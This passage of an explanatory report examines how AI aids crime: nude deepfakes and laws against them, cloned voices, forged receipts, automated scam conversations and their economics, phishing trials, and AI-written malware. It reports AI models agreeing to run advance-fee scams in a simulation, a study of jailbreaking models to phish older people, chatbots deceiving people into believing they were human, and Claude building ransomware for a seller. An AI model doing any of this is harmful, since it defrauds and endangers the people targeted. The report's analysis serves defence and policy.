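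| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | People who make or request fake intimate images of adults | No making or requesting without consent | 6 February 2026 |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, tool offence (UK) | Suppliers of nudification tools | No making or supplying; up to three years in prison | 29 June 2026 |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Those who market or use AI systems in the EU | No systems that make such images without consent, unless they have adequate safeguards; fines up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2026 |

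The American law acts late, because a victim, or someone acting for the victim, must first find the image and report it. Other people can copy it many times in the 48 hours that platforms then have to remove it, though platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Threatening to publish such an image to blackmail someone is also a crime, but the law doesn't cover images that their makers neither share nor threaten to share. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) describes Britain's new 48-hour duty and its new obligations for AI chatbots.

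In 2025 Britain passed a law against making non-consensual intimate images, but did not bring it into force that year. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Grok controversy prompted the government to act. The offence also covers requests, so a person who asks a chatbot for such an image cannot argue in defence that the software made it.

Rules for suppliers have to separate tools built for abuse from ordinary photo editors that somebody might abuse. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the supplier offered the tool for making fake intimate images. Suppliers have a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. The Home Office sent guidance on the offence to the police only in October 2026, so it is too early to judge how well the offence works.

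The EU ban relies on a similar distinction. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the safeguards providers can use. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Read literally, this wording might leave out many of the bikini pictures that led to the ban.

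Enforcement of the EU's ban on nudify apps started badly. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, describes an audit by the researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis. They found that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. To avoid the ethical problem that had stopped Gibson and colleagues, they uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman who does not exist. Eight of the ten sites removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only obstacle was a tick box to confirm consent. Because regulators had had only days to act, the audit shows that the operators did not comply voluntarily, but not whether fines would change their behaviour.

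Fines may not easily reach the operators of nudify apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found operators who used shared hosting and chose their jurisdictions to evade enforcement, and who routed card payments through cryptocurrency firms. Companies that depend on their reputation are easier to influence. The institute readily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores in March 2026, but the same searches found none in June. Open-weight models are even harder to control. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reports that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, undressed a woman in an image on request.

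### Cloned voices and video calls

In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but was reassured by a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about US$25 million. The fake faces and voices overcame a suspicion that would otherwise have protected the company.

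In most cases it is less clear whether AI was used. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a fraudster who sounded like his boss in Germany. The firm's insurer attributed the voice to AI software, but nobody has published a recording. In July 2025 a woman in Florida handed over $15,000 in cash after a call from someone crying in what she was certain was her daughter's voice. But callers were getting money from grandparents this way long before voice cloning, with only sobs, a bad line and the victim's fear, so a victim's certainty is weak evidence that the caller used a clone.

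Experiments can at least establish whether clones are good enough to fool people:

- Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.
- Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*, played listeners 80 voices, half of them human. Listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human, compared with 62% of the real voices. AI voices that did not copy a particular person fooled them only 41% of the time.

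The second result means that these listeners were barely better than chance at telling clones from real voices. If half of the voices someone hears are clones, a person who judges as these listeners did will correctly identify 42% of the clones and 62% of the real voices, or 52% overall, compared with 50% for random guessing.

It is unclear how well this applies to telephone calls. The volunteers heard strangers, whereas a mother might notice a word her daughter would never use. But the volunteers also knew that some of the voices were fake and had nothing to be frightened of, and a poor telephone line hides faults that a listener with headphones might hear. Both studies date from 2025, and voice models have improved since.

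Impersonation by telephone or email needs no AI, so the sceptics have a stronger case here than with sexual images. Fraudsters had already stolen large sums from companies by sending plain emails in a manager's name. Cloning mainly helps when the victim knows the voice and would otherwise have noticed the impersonation, as in the Arup case. Offenders also no longer need a talent for mimicry. Nobody has a good count of how many frauds succeed because of a clone, since police forces and banks record the loss but seldom have the audio.

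The best defence against a cloned voice is a check that works even if the listener can't tell it from the real one. Someone who receives an urgent request for money can hang up and call back on a number they already had for that person, which will reach the real person. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive used a similar check when a caller imitated the voice of the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. These checks don't help a victim who is too frightened to use them, which is why callers insist on secrecy and haste.

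### Forged identity papers and receipts

Early image models could draw a face but garbled text. By 2025 popular models could produce clean lettering, and users soon showed that the models could make a fake restaurant receipt with creases and a coffee stain. A forger who once had to find the right font and line up the columns could now describe the receipt instead.

The forgery is only a picture, so it is little use at a border, where a guard can tilt the passport to see the hologram and read the chip. But many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges open accounts for customers who send a photograph of a document, and employers reimburse expenses based on scanned receipts. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media bought a fake identity document for $15 from a website that claimed to use AI, and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury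 office that collects reports of suspicious transactions, warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023 and that criminals were altering or generating identity documents. An account opened with a forged document can solve the hardest problem for the novice fraudster in the earlier example, who had a perfect letter but nowhere safe to receive the money.

AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, told the Financial Times that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, up from none the year before. The company benefits from concern about fake receipts. Its figure is also a share of the fraud, so it would rise even if employees who used to alter receipts by hand had switched to an easier tool. To show that AI had led new people to cheat, AppZen would need to report the total number of fakes per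 thousand claims before and after AI-made receipts appeared.

Organisations can respond by checking what a document says against another record. An employer can compare a receipt with the payment on the company card, and a bank can use the customer's phone to read the chip in their passport. Both checks work equally well against forgeries made by hand.

### Marking AI content

If every AI tool marked what it made, anyone could check an image or recording for the mark. Developers mainly do this by attaching a signed record of a file's origin or by hiding a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content so that machines can recognise it. According to Faisal, the duty has applied since 2 December 2026 to generative systems that were on the market before August.

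Taking a screenshot of an image discards the record of its origin attached to the file. Watermarks are more durable, but heavy editing can weaken them, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computer can often turn them off. Operators who ignore a ban on nudify sites are also unlikely to obey a rule that requires labels. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that an image is real, and if marking leads people to trust unmarked images more, it may help those who make fakes without marks.

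Marks also do little for many of the victims described above. Someone who answers a call from what sounds like their weeping daughter cannot check the audio for a watermark. Most people who see a fake nude of a classmate may already know it is fake, and a label saying so would not spare her the humiliation. Marks are more useful to newspapers and insurers, which have time to examine a file.

Some cameras digitally sign each photograph as it is taken. An insurer can then ask for signed pictures of a damaged car and treat unsigned ones with suspicion. But the signature shows only that the camera took the photograph, so an employee can still get a signed picture of an AI-made receipt by printing the receipt and photographing it.

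## What changes when AI automates the work of a scam?

A cloned voice or a forged passport can make a fraud more convincing, but most of the work of fraud is clerical. Fraudsters have to write the first messages, translate them, answer the replies and record who has paid. AI office tools do all of this well, so fraudsters can hold many more conversations for the same money. The number of additional victims depends on how well the messages work and on whether people become harder to fool as more messages arrive.

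For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams between 2022 and 2025. In these scams, a stranger builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages and then steers the victim to a fake investment site. Most of the insiders were low-level workers in Southeast Asian compounds, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and kept up the conversations, largely from scripts. The other 13% took the money, laundered it and ran the business. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat so far, but nobody described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

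### A scam network in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network of accounts that very likely operated from Cambodia, probably in or around the city of Poipet. The network ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. OpenAI divides scams like these into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting.

The ping is the first contact. Workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to prepare social media posts and dating profiles for fictitious people. The zing is emotional pressure. They promised "risk-free" returns, wrote romantic messages, asked targets to keep the conversation secret and invented bonuses that were about to expire. In the sting, they told victims to pay a deposit to unlock a reward, an activation fee or a fine for a crime, and to send a screenshot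 of the transfer. They also made images of passports, legal notices and trading screens to support these stories.

The network also used ChatGPT for its own administration. Users drafted internal announcements, translated messages between staff, and kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. They made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts, and the criminal liability of people whom traffickers had forced to run scams. OpenAI could not establish any one person's circumstances, but other reports from the region also describe debt, fines and confinement, so some of the people typing the messages were probably victims themselves.

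OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Users mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but the company could not verify those losses. It is also unclear how many targets the same staff would have handled with an ordinary translation program, so the case provides little evidence about how much AI helped them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more automated operation, which the company named "Date Bait". The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service to attract young men in Indonesia. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human workers and automated replies continued the conversation. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to press them for larger and larger payments. The scammers also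 had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each target and the amount to aim for in the final demand.

OpenAI thought this operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, again judging by what the scammers typed. It believed the targeted advertisements did much to attract the victims. The chatbot handled the early conversations, most of which presumably brought in no money, and the scammers took over when a target was close to paying.

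### How well do the messages work?

An early trial found that AI could match human experts at phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected to receive marketing emails. The researchers divided them at random into four groups and counted how many clicked on a link:

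- 12% clicked in an ordinary scam email.
- 54% clicked in an email by human experts.
- 54% clicked in emails that an AI tool wrote after searching the web for information about each person.
- 56% clicked when a person also had a hand in the AI's work.

The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each recipient. The AI's emails therefore did as well as a good group email, but the study did not compare them with emails by an expert who had studied each target. Each group also had only about 25 people, so a result of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

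Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, compared phishing emails written by AI with ones written by people. They sent the emails to 7,741 addresses at a university as part of its security training. When a researcher spent seven minutes personalising the email for each target, 24.2% of recipients clicked, compared with 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails. Generic emails had similar click rates, 3.7% for the AI's and 4.1% for a person's.

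The AI was far cheaper, at about $0.03 per personalised email. If the researcher's time cost $20 an hour, the seven minutes spent on each email would cost about $2.33. Each click would then cost nearly $10, compared with about 30 cents for the AI's emails.

Czybik and colleagues say personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but the two groups differed. Everyone who received a personalised AI email had left information on the web that the researchers could find, compared with only 14% of those who received a generic email. Among the 600 people in that 14%, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the subgroup and the email. The average is about 6%, so personalisation by itself probably less than doubled the rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, published by BIFOLD, the institute where several of the researchers work, gives reasons why the danger may be greater outside the trial. The trial used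 small AI models that ran on local computers, and the recipients had received security training. On the other hand, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through.

Older people lose a lot of money to online fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California. They sent 268 emails, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The trial had no emails written by humans, so it cannot show whether an ordinary scammer would have done worse. Clicking on a link also does not mean losing money. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

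Phishing trials test a single message, while romance-baiting depends on weeks of conversation. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people text with two partners for a week. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people did so for the AI and four for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more, and some praised it as a good listener.

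The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and real scammers would probably do better, according to the paper. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps, which may not have been equally appealing. Installing an app is a smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings. The AI's lead over human scammers is therefore doubtful. But it did keep up a friendship for a week with people who thought it was human, and this is the most labour-intensive part of the scam.

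By late 2026, automated scam conversations could be very cheap. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), a study from the security company F-Secure, had ten AI models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations, and the whole experiment cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. The buyers were also AI models, so the 61% doesn't measure how many people would pay, but the study does show how readily the models ran the scam. Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, but most of the others took the money.

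### What a conversation is worth

Automating a scammer's conversations matters because most people who reply never pay. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why so many scam emails tell an absurd story about West African riches. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to work to answer each reply. A believable story would attract many people who become suspicious only after the scammer has spent hours on them. An absurd story puts those people off at the start, so the scammer can concentrate on the most gullible.

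Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, put the argument as a formula. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing somebody who does not pay. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if:

d × G > (1 − d) × C, or equivalently d > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 would pay, the gain from that person must be more than 99 times the cost of each failure.

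In a simplified, invented example, one target in 100 pays a scammer $300 and the others pay nothing. Each conversation brings in $3 on average. The scammer loses $2 per conversation if the labour costs $5, but makes $2.50 if AI reduces the cost to $0.50.

| Share of targets who pay | Average income per conversation | Result at a cost of $5 | Result at a cost of $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $3.00 | Loss of $2.00 | Profit of $2.50 |
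| 1 in 1,000 | $0.30 | Loss of $4.70 | Loss of $0.20 |

The first row shows why people fear scale. At $5, the scammer has to find people who are unusually likely to pay, or give up. At $0.50, the scammer can reasonably talk to everyone who answers, including cautious people whom an absurd story would have driven away. In Herley's model, an attack that costs nothing is profitable if anyone pays.

The second row shows why offenders might complain on their forums about saturated markets. Competitors can buy the same cheap conversations, so someone who used to get one suspicious message a month may now get several a week, and may have a cousin who lost money to a scam. If only one target in 1,000 pays, the scam loses money again, even with AI.

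A scam market can still have many victims when it is so saturated that scammers barely break even. If each conversation costs $0.50 and each victim loses $300, new scammers have a reason to join until only one target in 600 pays. At that rate, six million conversations would leave 10,000 victims.

The real cost of a conversation is hard to estimate. At Squire's 1.5 cents, the scam in the example would break even with one payer in 20,000. But the conversations that ended in payment in her simulation typically took only three turns, and her figure leaves out advertisements, online accounts and moving stolen money. In 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to AI models for conversations that last weeks. So far, AI has probably changed the economics of small, quick scams more than those of long romantic ones.

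*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the journal version of the trial by Heiding and colleagues, estimates that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. The first criminals to automate might see that gain, but click rates, and with them profits, would probably fall as competitors caught up.

### Crowds of invented people

AI can also write for many fake accounts at once. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes WhatsApp groups in which a newcomer would see half a dozen people discussing investments: an "expert" and several investors, some more confident than others. The scammers had written all the parts and translated the conversation from Chinese in one go. Seeing several people who seem to have made money may reassure a target who would distrust a single stranger.

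People also use fake accounts to harass others. OpenAI's February report describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement whose notes suggested a campaign against critics of the government at home and abroad. The campaign involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and its methods included mass posting and false complaints to get critics' accounts closed. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later notes suggested that the group had gone ahead without it.

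Text that is easy to produce with AI does not always find an audience. In a separate operation of Russian origin, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mostly because some of the accounts were more popular. Harassment depends less on popularity, since a threatening message only has to reach the person it threatens.

### Do organised groups gain the most?

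The documented cases mostly involve organised groups, which suggests that AI has helped existing criminals more than it has created new ones. Scripts and training already let inexperienced recruits in the compounds start work quickly. AI mostly helps the compounds work faster and in more languages. Gressel and colleagues' insiders mentioned Arabic, Cantonese and Portuguese, among others. In 2025 OpenAI likewise found that most of the scammers it banned were fitting AI into methods they already used.

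However, AI can answer messages for a fraudster who works alone. OpenAI's bans in 2025 included lone actors as well as large networks. A small scam like the furniture one needs no fake trading site or money-laundering department, and someone who could manage ten conversations in an evening might use a model to handle a thousand. The fraudster would still need marketplace and payment accounts that stayed open after the first complaints. Trials that count clicks, installed apps and simulated payments cannot show how much a lone fraudster would earn.

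### Slowing the payment

A bank can stop a fraud even when the victim believes the scammer. Since 30 October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for longer while they investigate. Kats (2024), in *UK Banks Will Have More Time to Delay Payments if They Suspect Fraud*, put the extra time at three days. A delay counters the urgency scammers rely on, whether a person or a machine writes their messages. Banks surveyed for KPMG's *Global Banking Scam Survey 2025* (2025) rated pausing and blocking payments as the most effective form of prevention, though this is their opinion, not a measured effect.

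Delays also affect honest customers. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* describes a New Zealand bank that refused to transfer $500,000 for a customer who wanted to buy gold. He complained that he had to pay more for the gold later. The ombudsman scheme found that the bank was entitled to refuse while it checked for fraud, but the customer accepted $1,500 from the bank for how it had explained the delay.

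### Making banks share the loss

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked by scammers into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, so the receiving bank has a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. Apart from forging papers, AI does little to help fraudsters obtain these accounts.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that in the scheme's first year, losses to such scams were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Some banks had warned that refunds would make customers careless, but according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud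 falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, there is no evidence that this happened.

It is less certain that the refund rule caused the fall. The rule applied to all banks at once, so there was no comparison group, and the law on payment delays came into force in the same month. Losses fell most at the banks that previously had the most fraud. Frontier Economics sees this as a sign that the incentive worked, but unusually high figures often fall anyway. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the scheme, which, as Ramsey explains in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, does not cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency.

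UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, responded that this type of fraud had risen by 19% in 2025. Both figures can be correct, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim and includes payments outside the scheme, while Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening, so many scams from the first year had not yet been discovered. The evaluation is therefore least informative about long scams built on trust, where AI could save the most labour.

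### Sharing signals and detecting fraud

A scam may begin with an advertisement on one company's site, continue in another's messaging app and rely on a third company's AI model, so each company sees only part of it. OpenAI began to investigate the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and passed further information to other companies and the authorities. Sharing information like this can expose a network, but scam centres often start again with new accounts. After WhatsApp closed one operation's investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had made false reports.

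AI can also help detect fraud. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten, too many for a busy inbox, would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

Long conversations are harder for filters to judge. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three popular safety filters, which detected none of them, probably because each friendly message looks harmless on its own. Phone calls are also hard to judge. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which describes an experiment with live AI warnings during a simulated call from a fake prosecutor, notes that a detector that relies only on the spoken words may raise false alarms.

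People can also ask a chatbot whether a message is a scam. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. OpenAI benefits from that comparison, and the two uses are not equivalent, because one scammer's request may produce a message for hundreds of people.

Defenders can make scammers' conversations less profitable. *Anansi* (2026) used AI systems that posed as victims and talked to job scammers to study their methods. If widely used, such decoys would increase the number of targets who reply but never pay. If half of the targets in the earlier example were decoys, only one in 200 would pay, and an average conversation would bring in $1.50 instead of $3. That would hurt a scammer who pays $5 for each conversation much more than one who pays 1.5 cents.

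## Can people who cannot program now produce harmful software?

One wrong character can stop a program from running, so people who could not program used to depend on those who could. AI tools can now write working programs for them. In the documented cases of harmful software, however, most offenders already had some technical skill. Complete beginners seem to have gained little so far, partly because they could already buy or copy what they needed.

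### From copied snippets to coding agents

Programmers copied each other's code long before chatbots. Someone stuck on a problem would search a website such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, then paste an answer into their own program and adjust it until it worked. Chatbots shortened the search. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, the study of AI on cybercrime forums, quotes a forum user who had tried ten scripts for listing email subject lines and could not get any to work as needed, until ChatGPT wrote one that ran the first time.

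With a chatbot, the user still has to copy the code across, run it and report any errors. Code editors with a built-in model save some of this work by sending the model the relevant parts of the project along with the request, so that the new code fits the existing code. A coding agent does nearly all of this work. It changes the files, runs the program and, if the program crashes, reads the error message and tries to fix the problem.

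Someone who is vibe coding describes the program and its faults in plain language, and may never look at the code. This works well for small jobs, such as merging two spreadsheets or tracking who has paid for a school trip. Larger programs tend to build up "technical debt", shortcuts that make later changes harder. After a few months of requests, a small repair may break something else, and nobody understands the program well enough to explain why.

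### What the user still has to know

Suppose a baker who cannot program asks an agent for a website where customers can order cakes. She has one within an hour, and it looks fine. But customers can read each other's addresses, because she did not know to ask for a rule preventing it. The site also loses an order whenever two people order at the same moment, which she doesn't notice because she tested it alone. When the company that handles her card payments changes its system, payments stop, and the agent keeps trying the same failed repair. A programmer would have asked for the rule, tested for lost orders and had a good idea why the payments had stopped.

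Better agents make up for some of this, since they can run tests the baker would not have thought of and ask about things she left out. But an offender needs the same knowledge and has to use it in harder conditions. The baker can try her site as often as she likes, while someone attacking a company's network doesn't know exactly how it is set up, and each failed attempt may set off an alarm.

Experienced forum members give beginners much the same warning. One wrote that people who don't know the basics of code cannot tell which part of a program broke and will struggle even to ask a chatbot to fix it.

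### Ready-made tools came first

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people committed most computer crime, often with tools they built themselves. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* describes how this changed. Newcomers began to run other people's tools without understanding how they worked. The tools were hard to use, so their makers earned extra money by helping customers. Eventually the makers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell the result as a service. Today one group may specialise in breaking into networks and selling access, while another rents out networks of hijacked computers. Some of these businesses employ low-paid staff with almost no technical skill.

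The baseline is therefore someone who has these tools and a little skill. A customer still has to find a seller who won't cheat them, choose a service that suits the target, and collect the money afterwards. Most of this work is business and administration, with little coding.

Ready-made tools limit what AI can add, as the earlier example of a four-step fraud shows. If these tools already give a beginner a 0.9 chance of having software that works, even perfect AI-written software could raise the overall chance of success by only about 11%.

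When thousands of offenders use the same ready-made tool, security companies learn to recognise it, and its makers often give it away once it has stopped working well. Security companies would not yet recognise a new program written with AI, so AI could help even offenders who can already get tools free, provided that the new program works.

### Six hundred firewalls

The best-documented case for a lower barrier comes from a report by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall is a device that controls what passes between an organisation's network and the internet.

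The attackers looked for firewalls whose administrator login page was open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. A correct password was enough because the owners had not required a second proof of identity. AWS saw no sign that the attackers had used any flaw in the firewalls.

AWS rated the attackers' skill as low to medium. They could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, and they used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and draft reports. The plans included time estimates and expected success rates. The attackers had so many different tools that investigators would normally have suspected a well-funded team of developers. The code was crude and failed in unusual situations.

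AWS knows these details because the attackers left their plans, tools and stolen data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. In several organisations, the attackers copied complete databases of login details and targeted the backup servers. This is typical preparation for ransomware, though AWS does not report that they ever demanded a ransom. Elsewhere they failed repeatedly because the owners had installed updates or closed off the services they targeted, and their notes on one victim described its key systems as "well-protected". The AI-written instructions were technically accurate, but the attackers could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan or work out why an attempt had failed. They usually moved on to an easier target.

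It is harder to say how many of the 600 firewalls the attackers could not have breached without AI. Software for trying common passwords on many devices existed long before chatbots, and someone who can run standard tools could probably have got into many of the same firewalls without AI. AI may have helped more afterwards, when the attackers had to sort the data from hundreds of devices and decide what to do in unfamiliar networks. AWS believes that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. Its investigators are experienced, but they had no similar group working without AI to compare with.

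### Teenagers in Japan

Japanese police have arrested several teenagers who allegedly used ChatGPT to commit computer crimes. The suspects in the two largest cases had been programming since elementary school, though headlines about such arrests can give the impression that a chatbot turned schoolchildren into hackers.

In July 2026, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old boy on suspicion of cancelling 46,812 accounts on the video streaming service Bandai Channel in one evening in November 2025. He has admitted the allegation and said he had no grudge against the company, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026). Police say he found a weakness in the service himself by studying its data traffic, then used ChatGPT to create the program that cancelled the accounts.

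ChatGPT plays a smaller part in the boy's own account. Hiru News (2026) quotes him as saying that he wrote the code himself, found that it took too long, and finished it in a different programming language with ChatGPT's help. If so, AI mostly made his attack faster. The extra speed could still have done a lot of damage. The program cancelled about 207 accounts a minute for nearly four hours, and a slower one would have cancelled fewer before the company stopped it. Blocking his internet address didn't help for long, because he changed it about 30 times.

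In the second case, police in December 2025 arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka who had allegedly used a program he made with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million sets of members' details from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), he had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. He announced the attack beforehand and reported on it live on social media. Jiji Press reported no confirmed misuse of the data at the time of his arrest. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) describes the arrest of a second suspect, who denies parts of the allegations. By then the Osaka boy's case was before a juvenile court. Such hearings are closed to the public in Japan, so it may never become clear what ChatGPT contributed.

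In an earlier case, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over mobile phone lines that they had allegedly opened with Rakuten Mobile in other people's names. The Jordan Times reported that they sold at least 2,500 contracts for about $50,000 in cryptocurrency, using a program developed with ChatGPT. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) described the program as the boys' own and mentioned ChatGPT as an additional tool. On either account, the boys also depended on login details that no chatbot gave them. They are believed to have bought more than three billion user names and passwords from a contact on the messaging app Telegram.

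### A ransomware seller who depended on AI

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported a case of someone who apparently could not have made harmful software alone. A person in Britain had used its model Claude to develop ransomware and had been selling it on criminal forums since at least January, for $400 to $1,200 a package. The seller had only basic coding skills and showed a "seemingly complete dependency on AI", unable to build or repair the essential parts without help. Anthropic banned the account.

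Anthropic inferred the lack of skill from the seller's requests, and this kind of inference can be wrong. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows internals very well and still left most of the programming to Claude. Heavy use of AI therefore doesn't by itself show that somebody could not have managed without it. Anthropic also gave no figures for buyers or victims. The seller's customers could already get ransomware elsewhere, so they gained one more supplier. If many such sellers appear, competition may lower prices, and even beginners who never use a chatbot will benefit from AI.

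The report's best evidence that people who cannot program can keep producing usable software comes from a different kind of fraud, in which North Korean workers used false identities to get remote programming jobs at American companies. According to Anthropic, they could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. They used Claude mostly for the visible part of websites and apps, which accounted for more than half of their use and is among the most common kinds of programming. An employer also tells its programmers what to build, and colleagues point out mistakes. The workers' victims therefore gave them much of the guidance that the baker lacked and that anyone writing ransomware alone would lack.

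### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show whether low-skilled offenders in general are becoming more capable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to attackers' methods listed in ATT&CK, a public catalogue.

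Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware (harmful software). Far fewer had used it during a break-in; for example, only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a network. In the second half of the year, requests for help with building tools became less common, while requests that implied the user was already inside a system became more common.

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

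They also checked whether more skilled users had higher scores, leaving out the points for technical skill to avoid comparing skill with itself. The correlation between skill and the remaining points was r = 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squared, this means that skill is associated with only about 8% of the variation in those points. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI lets people with little skill do things that once distinguished experts.

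A low correlation could have other causes. The study covers only accounts with enough recorded activity to match to the catalogue. Beginners who asked a few vague questions and gave up would have left little to match, and careful experts may have avoided a ban. If both groups are missing, the remaining users are more alike in skill, and skill will seem to matter less than it does. For the same reason, height is a poor predictor of who scores most in professional basketball, where nearly everybody is tall. Anthropic also had to judge skill largely from what people did with Claude, which could understate the skill of experts who, like the Russian-speaking developer, left the work to the model.

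The score measures concern, and Guru and colleagues state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Traditional formulas multiply the parts of a risk, so a zero for any part makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them, so working malware with no known victim still gets attention. Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first. But skill could have little effect on how alarming an account looks and a large effect on whether the attack works, as it did for the people who broke into the firewalls.

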